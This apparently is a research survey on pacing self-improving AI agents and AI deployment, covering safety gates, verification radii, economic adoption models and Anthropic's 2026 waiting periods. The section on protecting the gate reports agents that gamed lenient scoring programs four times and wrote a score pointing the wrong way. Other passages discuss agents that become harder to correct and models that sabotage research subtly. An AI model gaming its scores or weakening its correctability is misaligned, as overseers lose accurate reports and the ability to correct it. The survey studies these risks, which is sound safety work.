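With the algorithms on, the number of programming tasks solved, out of 52, rose from 24 to 28 with the model GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with GPT-5.5. Each figure comes from a single run. The gate for harness edits was off in these runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for everything else. When Sengupta ran that gate alone with GPT-5.5, it accepted no edits, so the agent worked as it did with the algorithms off, yet it solved 36 tasks instead of 29. This difference of 7 tasks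 between two runs of the same configuration is larger than either reported gain. None of these figures shows whether the gate prevents harmful edits.

A simpler gate in the same system gave a more useful result. Many of the agent's code edits failed to apply, and the obvious repair was to strip stray formatting marks from them. The system tested this repair on 34 failed edits. It fixed none of them, so the gate rejected it, though Sengupta says a person would have shipped it.

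### How many good changes a strict gate lets through

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) calculates what is lost by keeping to a strict error budget over a long series of changes. Suppose a gate scores every proposed change for safety. The scores of safe and unsafe changes each follow a bell curve, and the average for safe changes is one standard deviation higher. Scrivens calls any gate that decides from such imperfect measurements a classifier.

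Suppose the total risk budget is 1, meaning that the chances of accepting an unsafe change at each step add up to 1. Over a million steps, the best plan is to allow a one-in-a-million chance at each step. The gate then has to reject every change that scores less than 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. This threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average, and only about 87 in a million safe changes reach it. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept about 87 improvements in total.

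Scrivens compares this with a sound verifier, a gate that accepts a change only after proving it safe. The comparison assumes that the verifier can prove half of the safe changes safe:

| Steps | Most a classifier can accept | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

A budget of 1 is not strict, because if all million proposals were unsafe, the system would have a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one.

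How the error budget is divided also matters. Scrivens proves that if the allowed error falls as quickly as in the Statistical Gödel Machine's formula, a classifier will accept only a limited number of changes however long it runs. Sengupta's budget falls more slowly, roughly as 1/(k × (ln k)²), so the number of changes may not be limited in this way. The limit of 87 over a million steps still applies, however the budget is divided.

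The figure of 87 improvements depends heavily on how well the score separates safe changes from unsafe ones. With the same formula, the classifier accepts about 2,900 improvements at a separation of two standard deviations, about 40,000 at three, and about 600,000 at five, where it accepts more than the verifier does. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 for three simulated control systems, which would allow fewer than two improvements in a million steps.

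A developer can often increase the separation by testing more. If the noise is independent across tests, running 25 times as many multiplies the separation by five. Scrivens's limit therefore matters most for a gate that uses a small, fixed amount of evidence for each change. More testing does not help with a fault that appears only after months of use.

### A step size with a proof

Scrivens's verifier rests on a simple rule for the largest safe step:

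radius = safety margin / sensitivity

Suppose a robot arm's path stays at least 0.2 metres from every obstacle, and each unit of change in the controller's settings moves the path by at most 4 metres. Dividing 0.2 by 4 gives a radius of 0.05 units. Any smaller change moves the path by less than 0.2 metres, so the arm cannot hit an obstacle. The agent can try any number of changes within this radius without adding risk, as long as it measures each one from the original settings.

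To go further, the developer has to check a new version, measure its margin and calculate a new radius. Without a new measurement, two steps of almost 0.05 in the same direction could move the path by nearly 0.4 metres. Small steps are safe here because the developer knows how far away the obstacle is, and a developer facing an unknown threshold lacks that information.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested repeated checking on a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. After 42 recalculations of the radius, the model had moved 234 times as far as one radius allows, and the safety check had found no violations in 200 steps. That result depends on the quality of the check, since a stricter one with 50 prompts caught 20 violations that the simpler one missed.

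The sensitivity in that experiment was an estimate, multiplied by five as a precaution. Such an estimate may establish little, as an earlier experiment with the small language model GPT-2 shows. Scrivens counted a change as safe if it kept the model's prediction error on ordinary text below a limit. The margin was 16.3 and the estimated sensitivity was 0.168, so the rule gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the size of the trained settings. All 50 random changes within the cap were safe, but this is almost no evidence about the far larger radius the rule would have allowed. Random changes are also a weak test, because training moves a model in particular directions, and harmful directions may be rare among random samples.

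For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, Scrivens also derives a sensitivity bound from the network's structure instead of from samples. With that bound, about 12 training steps fit within the radius for a tiny model, but only 2 or 3 for one with about 7 billion parameters. If a developer had to verify the model again after every second step, verification would limit how quickly the model could change.

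The rule is hardest to apply to edits to text and code, the changes that agents make most often. It requires a known boundary, and nobody can measure how far an assistant is from becoming harmfully contrary. It also requires a measure of distance under which versions that are close together behave similarly. Text and code have no such measure, since one added word can reverse an instruction. Wei and colleagues also warn that small code edits do not make the whole process of change stable. Scrivens's theory assumes continuous settings, so even the limit on classifiers may not hold for edits to prompts. The rule suits a robot controller or another component whose failures someone can define exactly.

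### Limits on total reach

Some dangers depend on everything an agent could eventually become. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies one of them, losing the ability to learn reliably from examples.

One example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two groups using a polynomial, a formula in powers of x whose highest power is called its degree. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labelling of d + 1 points. The agent raises the degree by one whenever this seems useful. After 1,000 such edits it can fit 1,000 points perfectly even if their labels are random, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence of how it will do on new points. Each edit was the smallest possible, and slowing the agent down would only have postponed the problem.

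The capacity of a family of models is the largest number of points for which the family can fit every labelling. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps its general learning guarantee only if all the models it could reach, taken together, have finite capacity. The guarantee is that, with enough examples from any source of data, the agent will do almost as well on new cases as the best model available to it. Checking each family separately is not enough, because many simple families can form a very flexible one when combined.

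They propose a rule with two gates. One requires the new model's error on validation data to be lower than the old one's by at least

2e + t

where e is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any model the agent is allowed to reach, and t is the smallest improvement worth having. The other gate requires the new model to belong to a family that the developer fixed in advance, with a limit on its capacity. Every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least t, with high probability. The agent can also reuse the same validation data for many edits, because e already covers every model it could reach.

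That protection can require a lot of data. Apart from a constant factor, e is about the square root of capacity divided by the number of validation examples. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples, e is about 0.1, so a new model would have to lower the error by more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, the requirement drops to about 2 points. An agent that can reach more models therefore needs more evidence for every edit.

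The two gates also limit the number of edits. If the error starts at 30 percent, the best model within the limit has an error of 10 percent, and t is 2 points, the agent can make at most ten edits. Lowering t to 1 point allows twenty, but the total possible improvement is the same. Wang and colleagues find a similar pattern for ordinary training with a fixed type of model. Their bound on the gap between performance on training data and on new data depends on the sum of all step sizes, so 100 steps of 0.01 have the same bound as ten steps of 0.1.

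These results assume that the data come from a fixed source that does not respond to the agent, whereas a deployed assistant's users respond to what it does. They also describe the worst case, and large neural networks often do well on new data despite having enormous capacity by this measure. A guarantee that a system can learn does not make it safe, since a small family of models can still contain a harmful one. For an agent like the Infinity Machine, a practical version of the idea would be a fixed list of the tools, permissions and memory it may ever acquire, however gradually.

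### Protecting the gate and the ability to correct

Any limit fails if the agent can remove it. The two-gate guarantee holds only if the gates stay fixed or every change to them preserves the limit on capacity. Wu and colleagues keep their test outside the part of the system that can change, and Ganesan does the same with the Infinity Machine.

A protected gate can still use a bad score. The Infinity Machine's agents found ways to game lenient scoring programs four times, usually in their first round of attempts. In another run, an agent chose its own problem and wrote a score that pointed in the wrong direction. According to Ganesan, none of the system's checks caught the mistake. An error budget would not have helped in either case, because it only limits mistakes in measuring the score, not in choosing it.

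Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent can also pass every test of its behaviour while becoming harder to correct. Suppose an agent learns from both success at its tasks and people's corrections. If each edit to its learning procedure reduces the weight of corrections by 5 percent, then after 20 edits a correction has only 36 percent of its original effect. The agent may still behave well on familiar tasks, so ordinary tests would not show the loss. The argument rests on theory and a small synthetic experiment, and it is unclear how often this happens in real agents.

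One proposed test is to give the same set of corrections to each version of the system and measure how much its behaviour changes. A developer could run the test on a copy and compare the result with the original version's. If a set of corrections that once lowered flattery by 10 points now lowers it by less than 4, the developer should stop the self-modification, even if the system's scores are still rising.

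## Economic models of how fast to expand AI use

Economists have modelled how fast to expand a technology's use more directly than they have modelled self-modification or retraining. They disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to expand more slowly, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether a technology's harms appear only once people use it and whether people can stop using it afterwards.

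### When time alone reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and the damage in those sectors continues indefinitely.

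In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving in any given year, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. People learn this by waiting, and they learn at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

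A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

The lasting loss is the present value of everything the sector would lose by being stuck with the harmful technology. Sectors where the damage would be small should therefore adopt first.

In their numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Their formula then gives these adoption paths for two versions of the new technology:

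| Year | Probability of a disaster | Adoption if it improves by 2.6% a year | Adoption if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. Each time the probability of a disaster halves, a sector can accept about twice the lasting loss for the same yearly gain, so many more sectors can adopt the technology. The acceleration depends on sectors differing in how much damage they would suffer. If they differ instead in how much they would gain, learning favours adoption that starts fast and slows down.

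The faster technology takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with about 40 for the slower one. This is because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the damage grows as the technology improves. A lasting loss that starts at 1 unit a year has a present value of

1/(discount rate − growth rate)

which is 71 units for the slower technology and 500 for the faster one. Waiting a year costs only that year's gain, so a faster technology gives people far more to lose by getting stuck and not much more to lose by waiting.

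This result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption. The result also depends heavily on what happens in the distant future. Over the first 30 years, the same loss adds up to about 29 units for the faster technology and 24 for the slower one, so nearly all of the difference between 500 and 71 arises later. Someone who doubts that a technology will keep its growth advantage for generations has little reason to accept the 60-year path.

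Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government set a different rate for each sector. A single rate would delay every sector without changing the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring the others until a set date.

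### When only use reveals the danger

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) models learning by doing instead of learning by waiting, so people discover a harm only by using the technology. Under this assumption, uncertainty generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

The model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period, and if AI is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The probability that AI is harmful is p, and the second period counts for a fraction w of the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals that period's use as a fraction of full use, so full use reveals the harm for certain.

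Let b be 1, d be 4, p be 30 percent and w be 0.9. The expected result of full use in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2. If nobody could learn anything, nobody should adopt. But after a period of full use, everyone knows whether AI is harmful. If it is, they stop. If it isn't, which has a probability of 70 percent, they carry on and gain 1. The expected total is

−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43

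The information is worth 0.63, and the expected loss in the first period is only 0.2. In general, full use is worthwhile when

p < (1 + w)b/(d + wb)

which is 39 percent here, compared with 25 percent if nobody could learn. The denominator in Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign, but the calculation that leads to it gives a plus.

Now suppose nobody can reduce use once it has begun. Full use then has an expected result of −0.2 in both periods, or −0.38 in total. People could start with a smaller share of full use, x, and expand only if no harm appeared. The expected total is

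−0.18 + 0.61x − 0.81x²

This is at most −0.07, when x is about 0.38, so irreversibility changes the best choice from immediate full use to no use.

The effect of irreversibility depends on how worried people were to begin with. With the other numbers unchanged, the best levels of use in the first period are:

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, irreversible |
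|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the probability of harm is 20 percent, people would adopt AI fully if they couldn't learn more about the risk, but the chance to learn makes them hold back some of their use. At 26 percent, the chance to learn leads people to try AI when they would otherwise not adopt it at all. Gans describes this as delay for optimists and acceleration for pessimists. The second group is small in this example because irreversible use stops being worthwhile at a probability of about 29 percent.

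Measures that limit damage can also weaken the case for hurrying in order to learn. If better cyber-security cut d from 4 to 2, discovering the harm would avoid an expected later loss of 0.27 instead of 0.81. Full use would still be worthwhile, but the reason would now be its positive expected result in the first period.

The model's weakest assumption is that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to use. This makes the last thousand users as informative as the first thousand, which is why full use is the best experiment in the model. But a fault that shows up in a million conversations would often show up in 100,000. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a commentary on calls for a pause, recommends small-scale experiments that identify harms while they can still be limited, which is more consistent with this objection than the model is.

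### A trial before the full release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator that chooses the size of the experiment. The regulator first allows either a full release or a limited trial. After a trial, it either allows the full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The developer should release the system to everyone at once if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm to society. Otherwise it should run a trial whose size, n, is

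n = K × (aRN/K)^(1/(1 − a))

with K as the upper limit. N is the number of potential users, and K is the number of testers that would reveal the harm for certain. A smaller trial reveals it with probability (n/K)^a, where a lies between 0 and 1, so the first testers are the most informative. R compares the expected later gain from the information, per potential user, with the expected net harm now, per tester.

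With Gans's numbers, a million potential users, a K of 100,000 and an a of 0.5, R is 0.63/0.2, or 3.15. The formula reaches its upper limit, so the trial should include 100,000 people. If trial results are always conclusive, the expected total is −0.02 + 0.63, or 0.61. Full release gave 0.43 because it exposed ten times as many people for the same information.

If the probability of harm is 80 percent, R falls to about 0.08 and the best trial has about 17,000 testers. The best number of testers under the formula is never zero, because the first few testers reveal so much. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a fixed cost of running trials would make some systems not worth testing.

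#### Why taxes alone fail

The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm. Suppose developers receive the whole benefit of 1 per user as revenue and must pay for any damage after it occurs. A developer that agrees with the regulator that the probability of harm is 30 percent expects to pay 1.2 per user, so it won't release the system to everyone. A developer that puts the probability at 5 percent expects to pay only 0.2, so it will release the system to everyone. The regulator could multiply the second developer's bill by six, but only if it knew what the developer believed. A company also can't pay for damage that exceeds what it owns.

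The regulator could instead charge for the expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. With an 80 percent probability of harm, the charge is 3.2 per tester. A developer that shares this estimate loses 2.2 on each tester and runs a trial with about 17,000 people. A developer that puts the probability at 5 percent expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it is willing to pay for 100,000 testers. To set the right charge, the regulator again needs to know each developer's beliefs, and developers have a reason to overstate their pessimism because doing so lowers the charge.

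A cap of 17,000 testers works for both developers, since each will enrol as many as the rule allows. The result applies to taxes that rise in proportion to the number of users. A tax that took all of a developer's revenue above 17,000 users would also work, but it would in effect be a cap.

The cap is the right size only if the regulator's beliefs are right, because Guerreiro and colleagues use those beliefs to measure welfare. They also assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If a developer has good private reasons to think its system is safe, the cap restricts it as if it were merely optimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that making developers pay for damage works better when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides largely agree about the risks.

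They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then either allows a full release or forbids the system, and trials have no purpose. That goes too far, because even an irreversible trial leaves everyone outside it unexposed. In the example with a 30 percent probability of harm, if the 100,000 testers could never stop using a harmful system, the trial would still have an expected total of 0.53.

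### A speed limit when developers know more

A developer usually learns more about its system than a regulator does, both from wider use and as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning and ask what rule a regulator should set if it doesn't know what the developer is learning.

They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of use that the regulator revises as it learns. The developer may not exceed the cap and pays nothing while it stays below it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. For example, it might allow 100,000 users in the first year, then raise the cap to a million if no serious harm has appeared by the end of that year, and leave it unchanged otherwise.

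*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the two economists, covered only learning by doing. Its rule was similar in that the cap should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change.

The theory rests on several assumptions:

- The scale of use can never fall.
- The technology is either good or bad. Society gains from a larger scale if it is good and loses if it is bad.
- The developer knows at least as much as the regulator.
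- The developer favours risk more than society does, because it gains disproportionately if the technology is good or bears less of the harm if it is bad.

#### The best guarantee

In their first theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo compare rules, including taxes, by how badly off each could leave society, considering everything the developer might know and want. They prove that no rule has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit.

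The developer may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan. The harder part of the proof shows that a better-informed developer never leaves society worse off than that plan would. If the developer expands up to the cap, it follows the plan exactly. If it stays below the cap, its reason for doing so is also good enough for society.

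In Gans's example, society gains 1 if the technology is safe and loses 3 if it is harmful, so society should stop expanding its use when the probability of harm exceeds 25 percent. A developer that gains 2 if the technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful would stop only when the probability exceeds 67 percent, leaving aside the value of learning more, so society would also want expansion to stop whenever this developer chooses to stop.

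The argument fails for a developer that is more cautious than society, for instance because one scandal could ruin it. Such a developer might hold back a technology that society would like to expand, and a cap can't make the developer expand it faster.

#### The only rule worth keeping

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would do at least as well in every case and better in some. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the best guarantee against both unknown learning and unknown preferences.

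Other rules can offer the same guarantee at the start. A rule might, for example, charge developers less as they approach the cap. But this would encourage a developer to keep expanding after seeing worrying results, and the regulator would then drop the rule and flatten the charges so that the developer could stop. With the speed limit, the regulator doesn't have to bind itself in advance, unlike the central bank, which had to when firms anticipated its caution.

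These guarantees protect against uncertainty about the developer but not against a regulator's mistaken beliefs about the technology, because the cap is based on those beliefs. The theorems also don't determine how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, along with who should decide and how to enforce the limit, to democratic debate.

Over time, people can also make a technology safer, for instance through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by assuming that a bad technology can become good at some rate, which is lower when the technology is already widely used. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, though its level changes.

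Gan compares pausing early for safety research with pausing later. Pausing early is better if the research is equally productive at any stage and its results remain useful. A later pause can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date. Even then, the developer lacks the extra protection in the meantime.

### Gans against Acemoglu and Lensman

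The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early use might help people learn, which could justify adopting the technology in a few sectors as an experiment. Gans finds that irreversible adoption gives optimists a reason to slow down. In his model, learning would not be a reason to hurry if laboratories could discover every harm without releasing the technology.

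Three facts about a harm largely decide between them: how likely tests are to find it before release, how small a trial would reveal it, and how much use people could undo after finding it. These are the expected totals in the example with a 30 percent probability of harm:

| Choice in the first period | Reversible use | Irreversible use |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0.43 | −0.38 |
| Trial with a tenth of users, which reveals any harm | 0.61 | 0.53 |
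| Wait for tests that would find the harm half the time | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Wait for tests that would find it 90% of the time | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the only alternative to waiting is a full release that people can reverse, waiting is better when the tests would find the harm more than about 75 percent of the time. If a conclusive trial with a tenth of users is also possible, waiting is better only when the tests would find the harm more than about 98 percent of the time, or 88 percent if the trial is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting is therefore strong when the alternative is an irreversible full release, but much weaker when it is a small, informative trial.

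The numbers are based on the assumption that the harm in a trial is proportional to the number of testers, which isn't true of some harms. For example, an assistant might give people usable instructions for a chemical weapon. Experts can test for this without any release, whereas in a trial a single tester could copy the instructions and spread them. Waiting for the tests is clearly better here, and neither keeping the trial small nor being able to withdraw the assistant offers much protection.

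Flattery is easier to reverse, and under Gans's model, OpenAI was right to withdraw its GPT-4o update quickly. But testing for flattery before the release would probably have taken little effort and spared users the faulty version, so the episode is a weak argument for learning through release.

The effect of AI on schools is harder to classify. Acemoglu and Lensman use it as an example of irreversible adoption, because schools may be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning. Gans uses it as an example of what a laboratory would miss, because AI could demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, and later help them through personal tuition. Both could be right, which favours a trial in a limited number of schools. The trial would have to last long enough for students and teachers to adapt, since a few months might show only the early harm.

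A trial reveals least about harms that arise because nearly everyone uses a technology at once. Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work lists misinformation and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. If one company in ten automates a job, the displaced workers may find similar jobs elsewhere, so the trial looks harmless. Gans's assumption that learning requires wide use is most plausible for such harms, but wide use may also be hardest to reverse. In that case, people in the example should not adopt the technology at all if the probability of harm is 30 percent, but should adopt it at about half of full use if the probability is 26 percent. No regulator could estimate the probability of mass unemployment precisely enough to choose between these two policies.

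Both models also treat delayed harm incompletely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster can arrive late, but the delay doesn't depend on use. In Gans's model, wide use reveals a harm before the next decision. If a harm takes years to appear, rapid expansion exposes more people without revealing the harm in time for that decision, and the legacy of earlier expansion keeps growing. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because stronger systems have since caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That record is good evidence about harms that appear within three years of use but much weaker evidence about slower ones.

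## How AI companies pace their own work in 2026

In the United States, AI companies still mostly decide how fast to develop AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of other AI companies supported the call and that the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Eleven weeks later there were still no new laws.

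In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause but argues that companies should slow down enough to build AI safely. The essay quantifies this slowdown, describes limits Anthropic has placed on itself, and proposes stricter ones for a future law.

### What Anthropic has delayed, and why

| Measure | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining the next model | At least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |
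| Wait before a new frontier model does capabilities research | 14 days | A first step towards a speed limit |
| Pause in general release of new frontier models | Until safeguards improve | Protection against misuse has fallen behind |
| Proposed legal wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | Keeping models from building their successors without human understanding |

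Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic delayed this stage by six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His comparison explains why the delay puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but not why the security work should take six weeks. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

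Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model, one more capable than any before it, for research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks even a short wait stops a model from immediately starting on its successor, and that the company may lengthen the wait. The newspaper attributes the decision to wait less than the recommended 60 to 90 days to competition and pressure from investors.

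Anthropic's release pause has no fixed length. Eadicicco (2026) writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety measures keep up with development. Faisal (2026) adds in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic had found its protections against misuse too weak for stronger models.

The proposed legal wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Companies have used AI for parts of this work for years. Amodei wants to stop well short of the extreme case, in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding what they do.

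A waiting period limits how often steps happen but not how large they are, so a single new model could still bring a very large jump in ability. If each model must wait 60 days before it can help build another, a chain in which every model helps build the next can have at most about six links a year. With a 14-day wait, it can have 26. The limit holds however fast the research becomes, which is presumably why Amodei compares the wait to the control rod of a nuclear reactor.

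The legal wait would also cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. A company could avoid it by improving its model in ten small steps, none of them significant on its own. As with frequent retraining, the remedy is to compare each model with a fixed earlier one, such as the last model that completed a full wait.

### How much models improve during a wait

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models now reach about 27 hours. If the trend continues, the horizon grows as follows:

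| Time | Growth in task length | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times | 29.5 hours |
| Six weeks | 1.30 times | 35.2 hours |
| 60 days | 1.46 times | 39.5 hours |
| 90 days | 1.77 times | 47.7 hours |

By this measure, 14 days is short even in a fast-moving field, while 90 days covers most of a doubling. Most of this growth could still happen during a wait, because researchers keep working with help from older models. The table therefore does not show how much progress a wait prevents.

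Time horizons also leave out much of what research requires. METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. If judgement is the main limit on research, the ability to build a successor may grow more slowly than the table suggests.

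The measurements are uncertain. When METR (2026) updated an earlier version of its test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The upper limit for one leading model was 2.3 times the central estimate. An error that grew with task length would change the growth rates in the table, but one that affected every model equally would not.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's measure overstate the length of tasks AI completes in real work. The extrapolations give task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own work and 41 times those in Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If so, task lengths grow by less than a factor of 1.46 during a 60-day wait. The comparison does not measure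 danger, though, because a small improvement in one skill might enable a model to steal its own weights while hardly changing its average task length.

### How much a wait slows research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much time the measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports results from its computer model of AI progress, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The model gives a wide range of outcomes, and these are the medians:

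| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law that covered only large improvements would delay progress less. The estimates for the 14-day wait depend on the company keeping to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

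By the same model's estimate, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so pretraining that begins in January can use whatever the researchers have learned since November.

The delay could still serve its stated aim, which was to protect the next model rather than to postpone it. Anthropic says the delay helped it move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that count doesn't show how serious the issues were. But if the new weights are created six weeks later, a thief has to get past six more weeks of security work, even if later models are hardly delayed.

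In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures model to estimate how much a waiting period on the use of new AI models would delay superintelligence. They estimated a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The delays are limited because researchers keep working with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

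A simple formula shows how this works. If each generation takes longer than the wait, then

delay per generation = wait × (1 − research speed with old model / research speed with new model)

Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and the company waits 14 days before using it. During the wait, the old model does the work that the new one would have done in 7 days, so the next model arrives 7 days late. If the new model is only 10 percent faster, the same wait delays the next one by little more than a day. Waits therefore cause the longest delays when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when the danger is probably greatest.

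All these estimates depend on how much AI already speeds up research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this finding as a reason to move their forecasts earlier, and they now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Someone who finds Naam's data more convincing should expect a later date and have less confidence in the model's estimates of delay, which are given to within a few days.

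### What a company can learn while it waits

Waiting two weeks gives no evidence that a new model is safe if nobody uses it during that time. Anthropic's rule forbids only capabilities research, so the company can spend the 14 days testing the model or using it for other work. Even then, in the earlier example of delayed harm, 14 days without observed harm lowered the chance of hidden harm only from 10 to 6.5 percent.

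Some faults might appear only in the work that the rule forbids. A model could behave well as an assistant but make subtle mistakes, by accident or on purpose, when it helps design another model. During the wait, the company could give the model research problems that have already been solved and check its answers. That would test its skill and some of its honesty without letting it influence a successor.

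Such tests may not find much. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Models are also becoming harder to monitor. Repeating a test for 14 days will not help much if the test cannot detect the fault, and limited ability becomes less reassuring with each new model.

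A waiting period is more useful if the company spends it improving the tests. Faisal reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 specialists to safety, alignment, security and monitoring. Their work could help the company learn more from later waiting periods, but few new test methods are likely to be ready within any given 14 days.

Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and the sixty-day wait is long enough for them to examine a model and object. An agency could also lengthen the wait, much as the regulator revises an adaptive speed limit.

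People outside the company would still have to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check them, and METR says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

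How a wait ends matters as much as how long it lasts. The pretraining delay continues if security and alignment are not good enough in January, but the 14-day commitment, as Amodei words it, ends without any such condition. The company could presumably still hold a model back after a bad test, but a rule requiring the model to pass would be stronger.

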